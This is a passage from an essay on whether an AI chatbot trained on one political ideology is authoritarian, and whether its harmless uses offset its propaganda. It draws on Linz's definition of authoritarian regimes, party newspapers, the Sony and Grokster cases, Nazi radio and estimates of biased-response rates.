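Critics can accept all this and still object to how a one-ideology model treats the person who asks it a question. It explains land reform in the same tone as the boiling point of water, so it presents a contested doctrine as fact. Opponents can read a party's pamphlet and publish a reply, but they can't see a user's private conversation with a model. The user could ask for the other side's case, but a model trained on one doctrine may present it badly or with hostility, as the right-wing and left-wing versions did in Korver and colleagues' tests.

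The user may also not know that anyone chose the doctrine, and the few people who control the model can change everyone's answers overnight. Someone who learns mostly from this model would be much like a reader with a censored press. They would hear one view, could not see who had chosen it and would have no good way to find others.

This is a serious objection to many possible chatbots, but an operator could remove every feature it describes and keep the doctrine. The operator could have the chatbot name its party at the top of each answer and link to its opponents' programmes, publish its instructions, and let people download it. The chatbot would still be a biased adviser, and its users may still be badly informed, since a label didn't fully protect people in the persuasion experiments. But giving people bad information is not the same as authoritarian control.

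### Party newspapers and church schools

Free societies have long accepted institutions that teach one doctrine. For much of the twentieth century, *L'Humanité* was the newspaper of the French Communist Party, and *Pravda* was that of the Soviet one. Both praised Stalin while he was in power, but Parisians could also buy *Le Figaro*, whereas Moscow had no legal opposition paper. *L'Humanité* expressed authoritarian values without controlling what anyone else could read, so the doctrine doesn't explain the difference between the two papers.

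The ideology may also be liberal. A chatbot that answered every political question from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* would be tuned to one ideology, and it would argue against censorship. A government that banned it to protect neutrality would limit debate more than the chatbot could.

The comparison with newspapers is limited because people who buy a party newspaper know what they are buying, while a chatbot can look like a general reference work. Schools are a harder case, since children don't choose their own. Many countries let a church school teach one faith, but because the pupils can't easily leave, they also require it to cover certain subjects and admit inspectors.

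### Limited pluralism

The political scientist Juan Linz gave a well-known definition of authoritarian regimes in *An Authoritarian Regime: Spain* (1964), an essay about Franco's dictatorship. He described them as systems with "limited, not responsible, political pluralism". Under Franco, the Catholic Church, the army and the monarchists all had some influence within limits the regime set, but opposition parties were illegal and the public could not vote the rulers out.

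Linz added that authoritarian regimes lack an elaborate guiding ideology, which he associated with totalitarian ones. A regime can therefore be authoritarian with hardly any doctrine, which counts against the idea that doctrine makes something authoritarian. His definition depends on the limits a regime places on everyone else. For a language model, those limits can take three forms.

Exclusivity means that someone with power keeps rival sources away, for example by blocking other chatbots or closing newspapers. Compulsion means that people have to use the model because the law or their school requires it, or because they need it to get a service that nobody else provides. Concealment means that the operator hides the political line, so people don't know that they have a reason to object or look elsewhere.

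Exclusivity matters most because it limits pluralism directly. Compulsion does less harm if people can still consult other sources afterwards. Concealment alone is deception, and a journalist or competitor can expose it. But it makes an operator less accountable, which is the "not responsible" part of Linz's definition, and it makes exclusivity and compulsion harder to resist.

All three are matters of degree, and all three can change while the model stays the same.

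### Four cases

| Case | Are rivals shut out? | Is the line hidden? | Must people use it? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's assistant that names the party | No | No | No | Partisan |
| A general assistant with a secret slant | No | Yes | No | Deceptive, and more dangerous the more people depend on it |
| A chatbot with an official doctrine that the state requires | Yes | Often in part | Yes | Authoritarian |
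| A neutral model that everyone must use | Yes | No | Yes | Authoritarian, without a doctrine |

Promoting one party's ideology doesn't make an assistant authoritarian as long as other parties can run their own. If the party won power, blocked its opponents' chatbots and put its assistant in every school, the same assistant, giving the same answers, would become part of an authoritarian system. If the assistant urged people to ban the opposition, its values would be authoritarian from the start, and voters could hold that against the party, as they could hold articles in *L'Humanité* against the French Communist Party.

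A general assistant with a secret slant is harder to judge. Users who don't know about the slant have no reason to leave, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that they are easier to persuade than people who know the assistant's purpose. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about companies that train models to distort factual answers "surreptitiously" for ideological reasons (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Calvert considers the Commission's worry speculative. The proposal treats the problem as deception, which suits a market with several competing assistants. If nearly everyone used one assistant, however, a secret slant would come close to Stanley's worst case, since few people would have anything to compare it with.

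A chatbot that the state requires people to use fails most clearly. China comes close through exclusivity, although nobody there has to use a chatbot. Its rules don't produce uniform answers. When Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes". A few frank answers don't settle whether the system is authoritarian, because the authoritarian regimes Linz described also allowed some dissent while keeping the power to stop it.

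The same standard applies to democracies. The American order on "woke" AI doesn't shut out rivals, because the public can still use any model. A civil servant who is allowed to use only the approved model at work faces some compulsion, but can read other sources at home.

A neutral model that everyone must use promotes no doctrine, and may be more accurate than what it replaces. But its operator would still decide which questions count as settled and could see what everyone asks, and no rival could point out mistakes or omissions. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think that language models can strengthen the informal debate in which people look for information and hold their leaders to account. A single compulsory model would give its operator control of that debate.

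Scale matters here too. If a tax office made everyone file returns through one neutral chatbot, some people would find it inconvenient, but they could still get tax advice, and criticism of the tax office, elsewhere.

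## Do a model's harmless uses change the judgement of its main use?

A model's "main use" can mean what people do with it most often, what its makers designed it for, or the use that matters most. The operator of a party's chatbot could answer a charge of propaganda by pointing out that most people use it for recipes and letters, but that defence depends on the first meaning.

### Three meanings of "main use"

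A fire extinguisher is designed to put out fires, and most people would say this is the use that matters, even if it holds a door open for ten years and no fire ever starts. If we counted hours instead, its main use would be holding the door.

With a chatbot, the three meanings can give different answers. Suppose a party's chatbot gets 10,000 messages a week: 7,000 ask for recipes, letters and help with homework, 2,900 ask about the party's policies, and 100 ask what identification people need to vote. The party built the chatbot to explain its policies, but people mostly use it for everyday tasks. If it gets the voting rules wrong and some people can't vote as a result, those 100 messages may matter most.

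Frequency is the easiest of the three to manipulate. If the party added better recipes, everyday messages might double to 14,000, and the share of messages about its policies would fall from 29% to 17% without any change to the model's political answers. Design is harder to manipulate but also harder to establish, because outsiders have to infer what the makers wanted. Importance is closest to what people care about when they judge a model, but they may disagree about which use is most important.

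### Can a tool be good or bad in itself?

Some philosophers think that a tool is neither good nor bad, and that we can judge only what people do with it. Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill*, defends this view by asking where in an object its values could be found. The plans for a bridge specify its height, for example, but nothing about that number marks it as a prejudice. Pitt also argues that many people contribute to a product, each with their own aims, so even if it did contain values, there would be so many that we could hardly tell whose they were. On this view, the recipes and the propaganda are separate acts by the people who run and use the chatbot, and neither affects our judgement of the other.

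Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that we can often identify a value by looking for the reason behind a feature. High bars between the seats of a city bench, for example, stop homeless people from lying down on it. Designers also sometimes write their values into the plans. This is a good answer to Pitt for chatbots, since operators usually write system prompts in ordinary language, and an instruction to favour one party is much easier to recognise than a prejudice in the height of a bridge.

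Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, offer a more precise test. An object embodies a value if its designed features can help achieve that value, and can do so because its makers designed it for that purpose. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build dikes to protect people from floods. A bread knife can keep someone healthy or kill them, but its makers designed it only to cut, so it embodies neither health nor killing.

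They also distinguish between the value that makers intend, the value that the object embodies and the value that people realise by using it. A pacemaker that is likely to kill its users doesn't embody the value of saving lives, even if its designers meant it to. Gab's Arya may be a political example, since its makers wanted a conservative chatbot but it mostly argued for the left in the Washington Post's test.

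On this account, a model's harmless uses don't change the values its design embodies. A speed bump on a racing track may make the race more exciting, but speed bumps still embody road safety because their makers designed them for it. Similarly, writing thousands of recipes wouldn't turn a party's chatbot into a cookery assistant. The account is less useful when a slant is accidental. If nobody designed an assistant to favour the left, it doesn't embody that preference, although a reader gets the same one-sided answer whether or not the slant was intended.

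Miller's principle is easier to apply to a product with many uses. Under it, an object embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, if it needs certain features to perform that function well, and if there is no other reasonable justification for those features. This lets us judge a chatbot feature by feature. Its harmless uses can justify only the features they depend on. They justify pretraining, which the chatbot needs for recipes and nearly everything else, but not a filter that blocks the name of a massacre, which none of them require.

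Miller adds that people can think of some benefit for even the worst practices. Slavery lowers prices, but nobody should weigh cheaper goods against it. This argument is convincing for practices that are wrong in themselves, such as using a model to pick out dissidents for arrest, which no number of harmless uses could offset. But trying to persuade voters is a normal part of democracy, so we can reasonably weigh the benefits of a party's chatbot against its faults.

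### Video recorders and file sharing

American judges have faced a similar problem in copyright law, over products with both lawful and unlawful uses. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony responsible for people who copied programmes with its Betamax video recorder. Most owners recorded a programme to watch it once later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful. By five votes to four, it ruled that Sony could sell the recorder, since a product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Holding Sony responsible would have let copyright owners keep the machine from people who used it lawfully. The justices did not decide how much lawful use is enough.

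In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies that gave away file-sharing software relied on the Sony ruling. A study for the film and music companies suggested that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the software companies, holding that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. It relied on evidence of the companies' intent rather than on the percentage of copyrighted files. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that had lost in court over music copying. They also hadn't tried to filter out copyrighted files, and they earned more from advertising as people used the software more. In separate opinions, six justices split three to three on whether the remaining 10% or so was enough lawful use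 to satisfy the Sony rule.

The Sony rule isn't much help with chatbots, because any model that can write a recipe has substantial harmless uses and so passes. The Grokster rule is more useful because it depends on what the distributor set out to promote. If a political party gave away a recipe assistant and kept a record of how many users it had won over, that record would be better evidence of its purpose than the number of recipes the assistant wrote.

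Neither case is a close match, though. Sony's customers made the copies, whereas a chatbot produces the propaganda itself, which makes its operator more like a publisher. Sony's contact with its customers ended with the sale, while an operator can change a chatbot's answers every day. Copyright law defines which copies are unlawful, but a democracy has no similar rule against praising one party. An operator who hides a political line will advertise only the harmless uses, so the advertising may point to the wrong purpose.

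The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Systems intended to influence how people vote count as high-risk, except for tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A party's campaign chatbot would probably count as high-risk even if it also provided recipes.

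The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and to fit into many other products. Both terms can apply to one chatbot, because the party's system has a political purpose but may run on another company's general-purpose model. This division is sensible because it lets a regulator treat the party's choices separately from the underlying model's abilities. But the intended purpose depends heavily on the provider's own description, so a general assistant with a secret slant would have an innocent intended purpose.

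### The people's radio

The Nazi government in Germany used entertainment to support its propaganda. In 1933, only about a quarter of German households had a radio. The government had manufacturers jointly produce a cheap one, the Volksempfänger ("people's receiver"), and presented it in Berlin that August, priced at 76 Reichsmarks. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wanted radio to win over the 48% of voters who had not supported the government in March. Stations broadcast 50 of Hitler's speeches in 1933 alone, according to König's *Mythen um den Volksempfänger* (2003).

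The Nazis came to believe that such heavy propaganda lost its effect or backfired. Goebbels learned to limit political airtime because listeners wanted light entertainment, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Every Member of the Nation—a Radio Listener!* Music filled about two-thirds of the schedule between 1933 and 1939. König explains that the entertainment was meant to turn radio owners into regular listeners receptive to political messages, and to give them less reason to look for foreign stations. The entertainment also helped pay for the propaganda, since Goebbels's ministry was funded largely by listeners' radio fees.

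People mostly heard music on the Volksempfänger, but the Nazi government had planned the radio to strengthen its propaganda, and the music became part of that plan.

The plan was less successful than the Nazis claimed. The share of households with a radio rose to 65% by 1941, and the Volksempfänger accounted for about 40% of the increase. But Sweden and Denmark still had more radios per person, and König doesn't consider Germany's growth exceptional by European standards. An internal assessment in 1937 found that the set wasn't reaching most people on weekly wages.

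The radio didn't shut out foreign stations either. German History in Documents and Images suggests that its short range made foreign listening less likely for people far from the border. König rejects the common belief that the designers prevented foreign listening, citing reception tests and listeners' reports. In areas with reasonably good reception, people with a well-placed aerial could pick up about 20 German and foreign stations in the evening. In September 1939 the government made it a crime to listen to foreign broadcasts, which would hardly have been necessary if the radio had already prevented it.

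Historians disagree about how far the broadcasts changed minds. Some accept Goebbels's claims for radio, while others think his boasting misled later scholars. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with stronger and weaker radio signals as the content of the programmes changed. It estimates that five weeks of Nazi-controlled radio added 2.9 percentage points to the party's vote in March 1933, bringing it to 43.9%. The election came months before the Volksempfänger appeared and in the year when programmes were most political, so the estimate doesn't show that entertainment helped the party.

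For later years, Adena and colleagues found that radio increased denunciations and deportations of Jews where antisemitism had a long history, and reduced them where it did not. These results also don't separate the effect of the concerts from that of the speeches. The history is good evidence that a government can plan a harmless use to serve propaganda, but weak evidence about how much the harmless use adds to the propaganda's effect.

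People who left the radio on after a concert heard the next speech without choosing it, but a chatbot usually discusses politics only when the user brings it up. Using a chatbot for recipes therefore leads less directly to propaganda, unless the chatbot raises politics by itself, as Grok did with South Africa, or its doctrine affects everyday answers, as it did in some fine-tuning experiments.

### A small share of a very large number

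A developer can also defend an assistant by pointing to how few of its answers are biased. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. The company said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If we assume that each of them gets ten responses a week, the calculation is

1,200,000,000 × 10 × 0.0001 = 1,200,000

so there would be at most 1.2 million biased responses a week. If chance alone decided who got them, about one user in 1,000 would see one in a given week, and about one in 20 over a year.

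The figure of ten responses is a guess, and the total rises or falls in proportion to it. The 0.01% figure is from 2025, and OpenAI's models have changed since then. The user count may also include people who use OpenAI's other products but not ChatGPT.

The total of 1.2 million may overstate the harm, because OpenAI counted any sign of bias, which could be as slight as putting a user's phrase in scare quotes. Some answers may also lean left and others right, so their effects could partly cancel out. But the harm could also be greater than a rate of 0.01% suggests, because biased answers won't be spread evenly. They may cluster on a few subjects, or in the weeks before an election, and reach the voters who are still undecided.

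Censorship can affect an even smaller share of responses. Suppose that one in 100,000 responses from a national assistant concerns a massacre that the government denies, and that the assistant lies about it every time. Only 0.001% of its responses would be false for political reasons, a tenth of the ceiling for ChatGPT, yet nobody could learn about the massacre from it. By contrast, a party's chatbot that gave 1,000 users ten partisan answers each per week would produce 10,000 biased answers a week. That is less than 1% of the total for ChatGPT, although all of the chatbot's answers would be biased.

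### When recipes count

A harmless use counts in a model's favour if people can't easily get the same help elsewhere, and if the model couldn't provide it without the objectionable part. It counts against the model if it draws people towards propaganda they wouldn't otherwise have seen.

Giving recipes does almost nothing to justify a propaganda model, because people can get recipes from any other assistant or a cookbook, and the operator could remove the doctrine and keep the cooking advice. Whether the recipes make things worse depends on how the party behind the model presents them. If the chatbot carries the party's name and discusses politics only on request, the recipes are as harmless as the crossword in a party newspaper. If the party instead releases it as a cookery app, without the party's name, and has it turn questions about food prices into arguments about tax, the recipes are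 bait for political persuasion. The party then deserves more criticism than if it had offered only its manifesto.

When a useful assistant has an unintended slant, people still value it mostly for its everyday help. They could get that help from a rival, though the rival may lean the same way. It also seems possible to provide the help without the slant, since Google's Gemini, another general assistant, nearly always gave both sides in the Washington Post's test. The assistant's usefulness is therefore a good reason to correct it instead of withdrawing it, but not a reason to leave the slant alone. A developer who knows about the slant and does nothing will also find it harder to call it an accident.

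Everyday help may also make the model's slant more influential. Someone who has had a hundred good answers about spreadsheets may be more inclined to trust its answer about immigration. This is plausible, but experiments with a single conversation can't show whether it happens.

Harmless uses have the most value to people who depend on a censored national assistant. If the government has blocked the alternatives, a farmer who gets advice on crop diseases from the assistant may have nowhere else to ask. The government can't take much credit for that value, because it created the shortage, and the assistant could give the same advice without the censorship. A good domestic assistant also gives people less reason to look for a foreign one. The Nazis broadcast entertainment on the radio partly for a similar reason, to keep listeners away from foreign stations.

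The crop advice doesn't make the censorship less authoritarian, but it should affect what critics ask for. If they got the assistant shut down, the farmer would lose the advice and still have no uncensored source. If the government had to allow rival assistants, the farmer could keep the advice and ask a rival about the massacre.
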